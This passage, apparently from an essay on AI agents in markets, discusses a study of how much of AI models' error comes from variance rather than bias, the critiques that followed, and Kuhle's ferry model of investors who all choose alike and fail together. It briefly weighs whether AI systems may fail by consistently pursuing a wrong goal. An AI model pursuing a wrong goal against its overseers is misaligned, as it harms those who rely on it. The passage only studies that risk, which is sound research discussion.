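The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all available by mid-2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing software, and answering questions about AI safety. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function.

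Hägele and colleagues consider their most robust finding to be that the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were less consistent but about equally accurate. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that some questions have several answers that can be defended at length but only one or two that can be defended briefly, in which case the pattern would reflect the questions rather than the models.

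Model size had no consistent effect on the share of error that came from variance. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had a smaller share on easy questions, while on the hardest questions the share stayed the same or rose slightly. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

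The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the results on model size are mixed at best and that a ratio reveals little about danger. Under the paper's measure, a model with tiny errors would count as highly incoherent if most of them came from variance, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

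David Johnston, a commenter, defended the connection to goals. He argued that a system that is very good at pursuing a wrong goal should fail the same way each time, so inconsistent failures are some evidence that a system isn't of this kind. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, and the measure could count that randomness as error. Johnston's argument is reasonable, but he thought a fair summary would call the evidence extremely weak.

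This dispute matters less for predicting a market, because variance cancels in a total whatever causes it. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and the bias did not change. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, while a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. Variance makes up 40 percent of the small model's error and 67 percent of the larger one's, so the larger model is more erratic by the paper's measure. But the average of many independent copies has an error of about 6 for the small model and about 1 for the larger one, so a model that assumes ideal behavior would predict the total behavior of the larger model's copies much better.

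Variation between runs averages out only if the copies vary independently. For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues gave the model different sample questions in each run, which may have caused some of the variance. If all the customers of a trading service use the same instructions, any error those instructions cause becomes a shared bias. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw this by accident when some of their teams used an older prompt and others a revised one. In one model, this alone produced a correlation of up to 0.65 between teammates' deviations from the model's overall average on a question.

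The share of error that cancels also depends on the task. Scatter between copies made up only about 9 percent of the variation in error in Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation questions, but most of the error in Hägele and colleagues' longest tasks. Neither study included trading. In the double auctions described earlier, most copies of GPT-5.4 tended to wait for a better offer, so adding more copies would not have removed that tendency.

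### Rational investors who perish together

Agents can fail together even if none of them makes a mistake. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) gives the example of two ferries, one well maintained and one leaking. One ferry sinks on every crossing, and nine times out of ten it is the leaking one. Rational passengers always take the well-maintained ferry, which gives them a 90 percent chance of surviving each crossing. When that ferry sinks, they all die. Other passengers choose partly at random and take the well-maintained ferry only nine times out of ten. Each of them has an 82 percent chance of surviving, but there are always some of them on both ferries, so part of the group survives every crossing.

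The rational passengers all survive or all drown on each crossing, so the chance that any are left after 50 crossings is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Kuhle proves that they are certain to die out in the long run, while some of the passengers who vary their choices survive every crossing. This contradicts the survivor claim, because the survivors are the ones who don't maximize their chances.

Kuhle's proof requires an unlimited number of passengers. If a million passengers chose a ferry by tossing a coin, half of those remaining would drown on each crossing, and the chance of anyone surviving 30 crossings would be about one in a thousand. The rational group would have a 4 percent chance of lasting that long. A group whose members took the better ferry nine times out of ten would typically last about 40 crossings. Varied choices can protect a group permanently only if the survivors multiply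 fast enough to replace the dead.

Unlike a passenger choosing between two ferries, an investor can divide her money. Anna did this in the coin market, so no single toss could ruin her. Kuhle therefore adds a second model, in which a fund closes if its return falls below a minimum. Rational managers each spread their money over every available asset, which gives their funds the best chance of staying open. But they all end up with the same portfolio, so a severe enough crash closes all their funds at once. Managers who put everything into one randomly chosen asset fail more often, but some of them happen to hold an asset that does well in the crash.

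Rationality matters in these economic models only because it leads everyone to the same choice. Copies of one AI model with the same instructions and information may also choose alike, whether or not they choose well. If a thousand funds used such copies, they could all report profits for years and then close on the same day. An economist who treated those years as a thousand independent records of success would greatly underestimate the risk.
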